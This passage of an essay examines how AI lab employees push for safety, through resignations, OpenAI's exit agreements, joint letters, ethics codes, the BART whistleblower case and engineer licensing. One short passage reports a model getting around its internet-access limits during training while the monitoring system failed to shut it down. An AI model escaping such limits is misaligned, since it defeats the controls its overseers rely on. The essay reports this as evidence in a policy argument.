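Engineers who can't count on the law to protect them can still quit, or act with so many colleagues that the company can't easily punish them all. AI staff have done both in public since 2024. They got OpenAI to stop silencing former employees and made it respectable to ask for an industry-wide slowdown, but nobody has traced the delay of a particular model to a resignation or a letter.

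Seven people's statements give a fair sense of why staff leave.

| Person | Job | Statement | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team | May 2024 | Safety research lacked computing power and priority |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher at OpenAI | Spring 2024 | He no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly |
| Miles Brundage | Led AGI readiness at OpenAI | October 2024 | He wanted independence and freedom to publish |
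| Steven Adler | Safety researcher at OpenAI | January 2025 | Companies were racing towards AGI |
| Mrinank Sharma | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | February 2026 | Values too seldom governed actions |
| Jacob Coxon | Training researcher at Anthropic, earlier at OpenAI | September 2026 | Both companies were gambling with people's lives |
| David Robinson | Led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team | October 2026 | Launches came too fast for the care they needed |

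Only Robinson made the pace of launches his main subject. The others mostly objected to where their company, or the whole industry, was going.

### Complaints about direction

Leike's team was short of computing power, a different problem from being short of time. OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power to Superalignment in 2023. After resigning, Leike wrote in a thread quoted by Lawfare that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and "struggling for compute". He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, so he had evidently argued his case internally before resigning. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do, but OpenAI still dissolved the team.

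Two years later, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Such a low share in the first year makes Leike's complaint look well founded, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its pledge, which covered the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023 and was to run for four years.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he had also urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. He had noticed that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board it shared with Microsoft, rarely slowed anything down. That is close to a complaint about deadlines, but he left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave as it approached AGI.

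Brundage left OpenAI on good terms. He expected to have more impact outside the industry, with "more of an ability to publish freely", as quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*. OpenAI offered to support his work and disbanded his team. *End of an Era* suggests that OpenAI's reported plan to become a for-profit company may have influenced the timing. That is possible, but Brundage didn't give it as his reason.

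Adler left OpenAI quietly in November 2024 and explained why on X two months later. His work had included tests for dangerous capabilities, and he wrote that the pace of AI development terrified him. He argued that even a company that wants to be careful can't be, because others can cut corners to catch up. He wanted regulation, and testing one OpenAI model for longer would not have addressed his concern. He has since discussed the company's changing culture at length, including in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

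Sharma's letter is the hardest to use as evidence. In a passage ABC15 quotes, he wrote that "the world is in peril," referring to more than AI. He also suggested that people at Anthropic found it difficult to let the company's principles truly guide its actions. That remark could refer to a launch, a contract, or the general strain of working there. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research and that he had not been its head of safety.

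Caitlin Kalinowski, who was building up OpenAI's robotics organisation and was not on its safety teams, resigned in March 2026 over the company's deal with the Pentagon, as Marx (2026) reported for NPR. She wrote on X that OpenAI had rushed out the announcement before defining the guardrails. Altman had already conceded that the company shouldn't have hurried, and had amended the agreement days before she left. Her resignation therefore didn't cause the amendment, though earlier objections from staff may have contributed.

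### Robinson and the twelve launches

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models at OpenAI and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of his resignation. He resigned after three and a half years at the company and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

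*OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the staffer as writing, "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices." But he thought OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next and "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

Robinson's argument starts from what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He calls this trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that it "guarantees periodic failures". He argued that these failures grow as the models become more capable, and that one may eventually be too large to recover from. He cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks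 earlier and had written that there was a real near-term risk of losing control of AI irreversibly. Robinson concluded that if Christiano is right, companies have to get each model nearly right the first time.

If each launch carried a hypothetical 1% chance of a failure that nobody can undo, a company would run a 1% risk in a year with one launch and about an 11% risk in a year with twelve. Fixing the problems found after each launch helps only if the fixes reduce the risk faster than new abilities add to it.

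Events in the summer of 2026 gave him evidence that they might not. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened its controls. Then another model got around its limits on internet access during training. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, which its designers had intended it to do. Anthropic admitted that a configuration error had switched off one of its protections.

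Robinson wanted companies to copy industries where waiting to learn from disasters is unacceptable, such as nuclear power and aviation. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". He wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked in aviation safety, nuclear safety or risk control for the financial system. Other companies can check their own staff lists for the same gap, which would be inexpensive to fill.

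The comparison has limits because engineers know fairly well how a reactor fails, partly from accidents, while nobody can yet list the ways a new model might go wrong. Releasing the model to a limited group is one of the few ways to find out. Robinson partly concedes this, because he also thinks companies need a new science of alignment, meaning ways to make AI reliably do what people intend, before they build much stronger models. His complaint is therefore about direction as well as launch dates, and three more weeks of testing per model would not have satisfied him.

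Robinson, who had led the drafting of OpenAI's rules, blamed the company's culture rather than the rules. He argued that Silicon Valley succeeds through confidence, but dangerous technology requires humility. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). In an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, he put more weight on government regulation, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. The two positions are compatible, since a regulator could force a company to slow down even if its culture discourages it.

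His account is limited because he isn't a programmer or a data scientist, and he explained other people's tests rather than running them. But he joined in 2023 sceptical of talk about AI catastrophe and changed his mind while working there, which makes him more persuasive than someone who arrived convinced. Talking Points Memo raises the possibility that he absorbed his colleagues' assumptions. The bigger weakness is a lack of specifics. Press accounts of the essay don't describe any launch that went ahead with a test unfinished, or any objection of his that was overruled.

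OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was ensuring that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These are sensible measures against the summer's failures, but they don't address his complaint about rushing from one launch to the next.

The public response was partly hostile. The essay drew 146 comments on the technology forum Hacker News, and 爱范儿 found that most of the prominent ones questioned Robinson himself. Someone on X wanted every such farewell to disclose how many shares the writer held and had sold. Others suspected the essay was marketing for OpenAI's share offering, reasoning that frightening talk makes a product sound powerful. Disclosure would be useful, but a former employee who still holds shares would ordinarily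 lose money if investors took his warning seriously. A defender on Hacker News also fairly pointed out that people who need wealth before they dare speak may still be telling the truth.

No release moved because of the essay, as far as anyone has shown. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra five days before it appeared.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest case of a departing employee changing company policy is about the right to criticise OpenAI. When Kokotajlo left in April 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause. He refused, even though he believed this would cost him vested shares. The New York Times put their value at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

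On 17 May 2024, just after Leike and Sutskever had resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. They also couldn't mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

Altman responded on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it. He said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company.

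Piper then obtained the documents, and on 22 May she reported that the papers setting up the company that held employees' shares gave OpenAI broad power to cancel those shares or to exclude former staff from the sales where they could cash them in. Altman had signed the papers in April 2023, which made his denial harder to accept, though it doesn't prove he had read every clause. The correspondence showed that OpenAI had given some departing staff seven days to sign a long and complicated agreement. When one of them asked for more time to find a lawyer, the company warned that not signing could affect their equity.

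The following day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing clauses, except where the promise had been mutual. Less than a week passed between the first report and the new policy.

This easily counts as a changed decision, since Altman and OpenAI were answering the disclosures directly and no other cause is plausible. Several things helped that an engineer objecting to a launch would usually lack. Kokotajlo had refused to sign before there was any publicity, so he was free to confirm what others could not, and documents supported his account. Every current employee with shares could imagine facing the same threat, which gave the whole workforce a reason to be angry, and the threat made OpenAI look bad to people it wanted to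 hire. Backing down also didn't delay any product.

Since the change, former staff no longer risk their shares under OpenAI's standard terms if they criticise the company, though they must still keep its technical secrets confidential.

### What followed Coxon's post

Unlike earlier resignations, Jacob Coxon's drew public agreement from people still at Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in early September 2026, according to Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but raced anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

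Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said he was speaking for himself, not the company.

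These posts counter the usual suspicion that people who resign are bitter or misinformed, because Hubinger and Marks had current knowledge and something to lose. But they confirmed only a belief that the danger from the technology is large. They said nothing about a particular release, so their agreement doesn't settle whether Anthropic tested its last model for long enough.

It is hard to credit Coxon's post with any delay. Fortune had reported Anthropic's pause in training on 2 September, several days before he posted, and OpenAI had paused even earlier. On 28 August, OpenAI had also begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved Astra three weeks after his post, but gave its own test results as the reason.

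The chief executives did change what they said. By early October, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and Altman had backed the plan, although supporting a slowdown in principle does not commit a company to delaying a launch. Until then, executives from both companies had tended to deny that safety and capability were in conflict, arguing that stronger models usually follow their users' intentions better. Coxon may have added to the pressure on Amodei and Altman, but so had the hacking incidents and a letter from far more people.

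### From thirteen signatures to thirteen hundred

Signing a joint letter is less risky for an engineer than speaking up alone, because the company then has many people to punish instead of one. That personal risk is the main obstacle in the volunteer's dilemma.

The "Right to Warn" letter of June 2024 came less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from their agreements. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. Six of the OpenAI signatories, including all four who still worked there, withheld their names. They asked companies for four things:

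- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for it;
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks in public while protecting trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed.

Platformer complained that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. This is a reasonable criticism of the letter as evidence, but it is less fair to the signatories, who were asking for permission to give details.

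OpenAI had largely met the first request before the signatories made it, and its anonymous reporting line covered part of the second. Later rules, including California's SB 53, cover some of the rest. The letter put these ideas in one place, and legislators may have drawn on it, but how much it contributed is unclear because they could also draw on other whistleblowers' accounts and older statutes.

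Neel Nanda, one of the two Google DeepMind signatories, signed under his own name while working there. He said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers but thought staff should be able to raise warnings. Signing for a general right is easier than accusing one's manager, so such a letter gathers names more easily, but it is less useful in a dispute over next week's launch.

The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. It had more than 1,200 signatories at first, including some executives, and by September Nolan counted more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs among them.

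Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training partly in response to the growing staff concern that had produced the letter. If so, this would be the best example of joint action slowing a frontier developer. But OpenAI's own explanation doesn't mention the signatories, and both companies had other strong reasons to pause. The evidence suggests at most that the letter may have made pausing easier for executives, since they knew many of their researchers would approve.

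The executives who signed can delay a launch, and an engineer can quote their endorsement of slowing down in the next argument over a schedule. But the signatories asked for a means of slowing the field, and an executive can sincerely want that without delaying any of their own company's launches. A promise to hold a named model until its tests were finished would have been stronger evidence that a company would change its schedule.

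### Threats to leave together

The most effective joint action by AI staff so far was a response to Sam Altman's dismissal as OpenAI's CEO, not to a dispute over safety testing. After the board dismissed him in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

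The threat worked because nearly everyone had signed, they had somewhere else to work, and OpenAI was worth little without them. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee shares that the crisis had put in doubt. Staff who wanted to delay a launch would have less of each advantage. They would be a minority, the delay might lower the value of their colleagues' shares, and any rival they could join would probably be in just as much of a hurry. A testing team that nobody could replace before the launch would still have some of the same power, though no team is publicly known to have made such a threat.

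Google employees came closest to limiting a use of AI through a joint letter and resignations. In 2018, about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google then announced that it wouldn't renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The timing and contemporary reports of what executives told staff are strong evidence that the protest influenced these decisions. However, Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

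Campaigners at Google DeepMind have had less success. In May 2024, about 200 employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In August, TIME reported that they had received no meaningful response. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons.

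These campaigns are about who uses the technology. A recognised union might make little progress in a dispute about testing time, because when British law obliges an employer to bargain with a union, the obligation covers only pay, hours and holidays. Staff would have to negotiate separately for a say in release dates. A union could more easily help by representing a member whom the company punished for objecting, which would make it less risky for everyone else to speak up.

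### Leaving and staying

Most people who left said they wanted to speak freely, or found that this freedom was the main thing they gained. Kokotajlo said that he and his wife had decided it was worth more to them than the shares. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety in March 2025, Brundage accused the company of rewriting its own history. He argued that the post would lead OpenAI to favour releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Thiokol's engineers faced the same burden of proof in 1986 and could not meet it. An employee working on OpenAI's next release might have found it awkward to criticise this standard in public.

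Giving up a salary to resign makes a person more credible, but the effect weakens as more people do it. One Hacker News user claimed that such farewells now appeared every two weeks, and Robinson himself acknowledged that the resignation essay had become something of a cliché.

People who resign lose access to the company's internal work. Robinson can describe how OpenAI prepared 12 launches, but he can't read a draft of the next safety report or ask why a test is missing from it. The colleagues who stay also lose an ally. After Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight more AGI safety researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo said the resignations had decimated the group. Gizmodo lists later departures, including that of Andrea Vallone, who led research on mental health. It also lists two in July 2026, those of Josh Achiam, who had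 testified for OpenAI that spring, and Johannes Heidecke, who ran its safety teams.

Hirschman feared that the people who care most would leave first, as happened at OpenAI. It isn't certain that their leaving weakened the teams. OpenAI may already have been losing interest in safety work, and they may have left because of that. Some of the work also moved elsewhere when Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to continue his research.

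Several employees who left wanted their colleagues to stay. Leike ended his thread by telling OpenAI's employees that they could bring about the cultural change the company needed and that he was counting on them. Brundage warned his colleagues against groupthink and urged them to keep raising concerns. This advice has a practical basis, because someone has to be present when the company reviews a launch.

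Hubinger and Marks show that, at Anthropic at least, senior staff can stay and still say alarming things in public. A junior tester might not have the same freedom. Staying also harms people's judgment in ways that are hard to see from inside. The company's assumptions feel more natural each year, and people can justify almost any launch by believing that their presence does some good. Coxon thought this had happened to his colleagues at Anthropic, who understood the risks and raced anyway.

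People who stayed have a better record of influencing release dates than people who left. OpenAI's preparedness team got its fallback for the GPT-4o launch by negotiating from inside, and none of the seven people in the table can cite an equally specific effect on a launch. The hospital software engineer also won his reassessment while he still had the job. A threat to leave can give a company a reason to move a date, but most resignation letters appear after the writer has gone, when the company has nothing left to gain by agreeing.

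## Do codes of ethics and professional bodies help?

An engineer who stays and objects can also appeal to her profession's code of ethics. Three associations based in the United States publish the codes an AI engineer is most likely to encounter. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) serves people who work in computing, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers electrical engineering and much of computing. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) mainly represents state-licensed engineers. All three codes put the public ahead of the employer, but they differ on what an engineer must do when a manager overrules her on safety.

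### What an overruled engineer must do

The NSPE code has the most exact rule. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". She may approve only engineering documents that conform to applicable standards. She must also keep her employer's information confidential unless the law or the code authorises disclosure.

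The ACM's code of ethics (2018), revised for the first time since 1992, requires an engineer to report any sign of a risk that might cause harm, even if nobody has overruled her yet. If leaders do nothing, she may have to blow the whistle, though she should assess the situation carefully first, because a misguided report can also do harm. The code lets her give confidential information to the appropriate authorities if it is evidence of a breach of the law, her organisation's rules or the code itself. That exception is broad, but the ACM can't release her from a confidentiality agreement with her employer.

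Members of the IEEE agree to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The IEEE doesn't say whom they should tell, so a member could reasonably think that telling her manager is enough.

| | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to inform | Report any sign of a risk that might cause harm | Promptly disclose dangers to the public | Notify the employer or client when overruled and life or property is in danger |
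| Refusal | Her own ethical judgement decides whether she takes on the work | No specific rule | Approve only documents that meet applicable standards |
| Going to authorities | May be necessary if leaders don't act | Not specified | Required where appropriate |

The NSPE's rule also deals with the volunteer's dilemma, in which each witness waits for another to speak, by putting the duty on the engineer whose judgement was overruled. The ACM's duty falls on everyone who notices the risk.

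Engineers can find the right authority much more easily for a building than for an AI model. In one case, the NSPE's ethics board approved of an engineer's warning to a town official, but required him to go to county or state building officials if nobody dealt with the problem within a set time. A building official can usually order people out of an unsafe structure, but California's attorney general has no such clear power over the lawful release of a model.

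The ACM's code is the only one of the three with a rule written for machine learning. Under that rule, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently while it is in use, or not deploy it. The rule doesn't specify how many days of testing are enough. An engineer could cite it to argue that doubt should count against a launch, but her company could also cite it to justify launching and then monitoring the system closely, which is roughly what OpenAI means by iterative deployment.

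### A six-month delay for more tests

The NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on cases involving unnamed engineers, and one from 1996, *Software Design Testing*, resembles a dispute over a model launch. "Engineer A" helps design software for facilities such as nuclear and water plants. His tests show that the software is safe under existing standards, but he knows that a standards body is about to release new draft standards, which the software may not meet.

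The further tests he has in mind would delay the software by at least six months. The company would lose money and fall behind its competitors, some staff might lose their jobs, and utility customers would pay higher rates in the meantime. Management asks him whether the tests are necessary.

The board conceded that engineers have to balance safety against cost, and that the right amount of testing depends on the facts of each case and on professional judgement. It said the money, the jobs and the delay were relevant to the company's decision about whether to run the tests, but that Engineer A should leave them out when deciding whether to recommend the tests. The board advised him to write a technical report setting out his results and the new testing procedure. It concluded that he had a duty to recommend more testing and explain why the software needed it, so that the company could make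 an informed decision.

A tester with a deadline who thinks a model needs three weeks of testing should ask for three weeks, even if she expects to get only one. Otherwise the executives may never learn that they are accepting a risk. Thiokol's managers mixed the engineering decision with the management decision before the Challenger launch, when one of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat.

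The case is easy, though, because management wanted the software to be safe and had asked for Engineer A's opinion. A company could read his report, decline the tests and still do everything the board expected. Engineer A might then turn to the rule about being overruled, but it applies only when life or property is in danger, and so far he has only a doubt. The rule about approving documents wouldn't help him either, since the software meets current standards.

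### An experiment with the ACM's code

A code of ethics can help only if engineers know it and act on it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States who had at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and linked to the full text. They told the others only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

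Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios by choosing one of two actions or saying they were unsure. Most of the scenarios came from programmers' questions on an online forum, about topics such as collecting user data, being honest with customers, and managing staff and time. Others came from an earlier study of business students. Two resembled well-known scandals, including Volkswagen's use of software that cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test.

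The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. McNamara and colleagues could check which students had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the company's background page, and excluding the two who had done neither did not change the result.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of those who didn't. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers could not distinguish even that gap from chance. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics.

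A bigger limit is that participants reported what they would do, with no job or launch at stake. They read a reminder of the code and faced no penalty for ignoring it. The null result is therefore evidence that giving staff a code doesn't by itself improve their decisions. It doesn't show whether a code would help if a company had to answer an engineer who invoked it, or if an engineer who ignored it could lose the right to practise. Research in other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect.

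In the survey questions at the end, only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had a code, so a developer who cites it in a meeting may have to explain what it is. In the same section, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them was willing to write the test-evading software. Students who didn't mention it were more willing. Students who follow the news may simply be more careful people, but the result gives some support to teaching ethics through real cases.

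### Enforcement against members only

The associations have little power to enforce their codes. The ACM accepts complaints only about its own members and those of its special interest groups. The heaviest penalty at the IEEE is loss of membership, according to IEEE's *Member Conduct Committee*. The committee that could impose discipline did so once in roughly its first 18 years.

A manager who orders a shortened test may not belong to either association, and one who does can resign his membership. His company isn't a member and has made no commitments to the associations. Nor can the associations withdraw an engineer's licence, since only a state can do that.

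Codes can still help an engineer who wants to refuse. She can tell her manager that her profession forbids what he is asking, which is less personal than accusing him of recklessness. Colleagues who know the same code can back her up without working out their own position from scratch. If the company dismisses her, she can ask a court to treat the code as evidence of what a responsible engineer should have done. Three engineers in California came close to testing that argument in the 1970s.

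### The BART engineers

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) was building a railway around San Francisco and had contracted Westinghouse to provide the computerized system that would control the trains. Holger Hjortsvang, a systems engineer at BART, thought nobody was supervising this work properly. Unger recounts in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* (1973) that Hjortsvang warned his superiors in five memos, beginning in April 1969. In one report, Hjortsvang predicted that the finished system would fail and stop a train once every three and a half hours on average.

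Max Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with Hjortsvang, also complained and was told not to become a troublemaker. Robert Bruder, an electrical engineer in another section, objected to how BART was supervising the installation and tests, and to the unrealistic opening dates it was giving the public. Their managers did not act on the complaints.

In late 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors, and Helix told the press. Friedlander's *Case Three Engineers vs BART* reports that Hjortsvang later called this the worst thing Helix could have done for their proposals. In February 1972 the board backed management by a large majority. Management found out who had talked to Helix, and in early March it dismissed all three without giving written reasons.

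BART began carrying passengers that September, almost three years behind schedule. Three weeks later, a faulty component corrupted a speed command, and a train sped up when it should have slowed down. It ran past the end of the line at Fremont and injured several people. Several independent studies confirmed the engineers' main concerns.

### What the professional societies did

Bruder belonged to the California Society of Professional Engineers, and he called its president just before the February board meeting. The society's members quickly investigated, found the warnings sound and sent a report to the State Senate in June 1972. The legislature's own investigators acknowledged the report as their starting point but did not mention the three men. The society had a real effect, although it did not stop the railway from opening that September.

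The society's support did not last. In November 1972 some of its officers, including the president who had taken Bruder's call, charged the local chapter with unethical conduct for investigating BART. They cited a rule in the society's code against criticising other engineers. The society's board rejected the charge and commended the chapter. But Unger's encyclopedia article *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case* reports that the society had dropped out by the end of the year, apparently under pressure from members who worked for the firms building the railway. A professional body that depends on members from the largest AI companies could face the same pressure.

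An IEEE committee published an account of the case in September 1973 and in March 1974 asked the IEEE's directors to intervene. On 9 January 1975, nearly three years after the dismissals, the IEEE filed a brief in the engineers' lawsuit against BART. The brief argued that an engineer's employment contract contains an unwritten term that she will protect the public, and that an employer who dismisses her for doing so breaks the contract. It took no position on the facts of the case.

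Shortly afterwards BART offered to settle. The engineers had sued for $885,000 and reportedly accepted $75,000 between them. They needed the money and couldn't be sure of winning, partly because they had falsely denied to management that they were behind Helix's intervention. The brief probably helped prompt the offer, but the settlement meant no court ruled on the brief's argument.

The three engineers took one to two years to rebuild their careers, and Blankenzee accused BART of discouraging other employers from hiring him. In 1978 an IEEE group gave them its first award for service in the public interest, with $750 each.

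Stephen Unger, a professor at Columbia University, is the main source for this story. He was not neutral, because he led the campaign for the IEEE to support the three engineers. He also worked mostly from documents and letters, and BART refused to explain the dismissals. Still, the crash and the independent studies support the most important part of his account.

Lawyers have used the IEEE's argument in later cases. Unger cites the case of Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company who objected to testing a medicine that contained a lot of saccharin. In 1980 New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a dismissal could be unlawful if it violated a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code could sometimes express such a mandate. But Pierce lost because the judges saw her dispute as a difference of medical opinion. An AI company would probably describe most arguments about testing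 time in the same way. An engineer would have a stronger case if her company had told her to break a specific rule, but the codes contain few such rules.

### The hotline that the IEEE closed

The BART case also led the IEEE to set up a committee in 1978 to support engineers whose ethical conduct had put their jobs at risk. The committee soon backed Virginia Edgerton, who had lost her job after warning about a computer system that affected New York City's emergency calls. It then did almost nothing for 18 years, probably because few IEEE members had heard of it.

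In August 1996 the IEEE opened an ethics hotline, where volunteers answered engineers' questions, usually within a few days. It received one or two calls a week. One caller, a software engineer at a hospital, reported that his team was building part of an intensive care monitoring system and was so far behind that it planned to cut back on testing. Unger, who answered many of the calls himself, doesn't record what happened to that project, but he reports that several callers resolved their problems with the hotline's help and that volunteers advised others to drop the matter and look for another job. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IEEE Ethics*, the IEEE's directors also voted to support Salvador Castro, an engineer who had lost his job after reporting a defect in medical equipment for infants.

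The IEEE's executive committee closed the hotline after a year because its lawyers feared lawsuits. It kept the hotline closed even after its task force had recommended reopening it and had obtained insurance quotes of about $5,000 a year for $1 million of cover. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, an association of similar size, was then answering more than 7,000 ethics calls a year and had never been sued over them. IEEE ethics volunteers also planned a fund, financed by donations, to help engineers in such disputes, but never launched it because the lawyers worried about the IEEE's tax status.

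In 2005 the IEEE formally barred its ethics committee from disputes between members and their employers, according to *Key Milestones Missing From an Ethics Support Timeline on The Institute*, a 2017 IEEE Spectrum article by Unger and other critics. The critics had asked the IEEE to justify the restriction and received no answer. An association has reasons to be cautious, since it hears only the employee's side and has no right to inspect the company's records. But the hotline gave only informal advice and never claimed to speak for the IEEE.

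At the end of 2025, the IEEE's reporting line was no use to AI staff in a dispute over a launch, because it accepted reports only about the IEEE's own business and activities. The IEEE advised members who needed help with an employer to find their own lawyer or consult the employer. The ACM, by contrast, invited people to send ethical quandaries to a blog called "Ask an Ethicist" when it published its 2018 code. The blog may help an engineer think through a general problem, but she can hardly share the details of an unreleased model there.

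A professional body could do more for AI staff at little expense by reviving the 1996 hotline with volunteers who understand model testing. They could help a tester work out whether her concern involves a breach of company rules or the law, and how to put it in writing before the release review. She would have to describe the problem without revealing confidential information, which would limit the advice. Even so, she would get it while she still had her job and the company could still delay the release, whereas the BART engineers got the IEEE's help only after they had lost their jobs.

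## Would licensing give AI engineers the power to refuse?

A manager can ignore an engineer who quotes a code of ethics, but most large building projects can't go ahead without a licensed engineer's seal. The seal is a personal stamp that the engineer puts on the plans with her signature, and the building authority won't issue a permit without it. No US state requires anything similar before a company releases an AI model.

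### What the seal changes

To earn a professional engineer licence in the United States, a candidate usually completes an accredited four-year degree, passes an exam on engineering fundamentals, works for four years under a licensed engineer and passes a second exam. Each state sets its own rules, can withdraw the licence for misconduct and decides which plans need a professional seal. The Maryland Aviation Administration's *Professional Seal Requirements* call for one on every sheet of the drawings for a building permit.

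An engineer who seals plans is personally responsible for them. In Missouri, that responsibility covers the whole engineering project unless she attaches a signed statement limiting it to particular documents, as the state Court of Appeals explained in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). She commits a misdemeanour if she seals plans that neither she nor people under her immediate supervision prepared. Utah's statute, reproduced by CounselStack, requires her to thoroughly review and correct her part before submitting it.

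A rule like this would have helped Ruth, the invented tester whose managers cut her safety testing from three weeks to one. She can ask for the other two weeks, but her managers can refuse and launch anyway. If the law required her seal, they couldn't launch until she was satisfied that the model was safe. She wouldn't have to prove that it was dangerous, which Thiokol's engineers could not do for the shuttle's O-rings.

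She could also refuse without accusing anyone of recklessness, by explaining that she could lose her licence if she signed. Her managers would have a reason to consult her when they planned the schedule, because a refusal in the final week would be expensive. They could still dismiss her unless another law prohibited it.

### Finding a more willing signatory

An employer who can't persuade one engineer can look for another. Before the Challenger launch, NASA wanted Thiokol's recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, refused to sign it, so Joe Kilminster signed it in Utah.

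Suppose, with invented numbers, that each qualified engineer has an 80% chance of refusing to sign a particular release, and that each decides independently. A company that can ask only one engineer has a 20% chance of getting a signature. If it can ask five, the chance is 67%, and with ten it is 89%. Engineers who look at the same evidence won't decide fully independently, so asking more of them would help the company less than in this example, but it would still help, particularly when the evidence is unclear.

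Licensing boards can make the search harder by restricting who may seal work that someone else began. In a Missouri case that Ott Law describes, an architect refused to seal his plans until the client paid him an extra $17,000. The client hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, who reviewed the plans, changed them and sealed them. Nobody claimed that Bird's plans were substandard, but the state board sought to discipline him because he hadn't supervised the earlier work.

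A strict rule against replacing the signatory would protect an engineer who refuses over safety, but also one who is holding out for money. A better rule for AI releases might allow a second signatory but require her to read the first one's objections and answer them in writing. The company could then still proceed despite an unjustified refusal, but it couldn't hide valid objections.

### The industrial exemption

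Most engineers in American industry don't need a licence, because most states have some form of industrial exemption for engineers employed by manufacturers and similar firms. Missouri's version covers full-time employees whose engineering relates to making, selling or installing their employer's products. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) counts licensing exemptions of various kinds in 53 states and territories and wants to end them.

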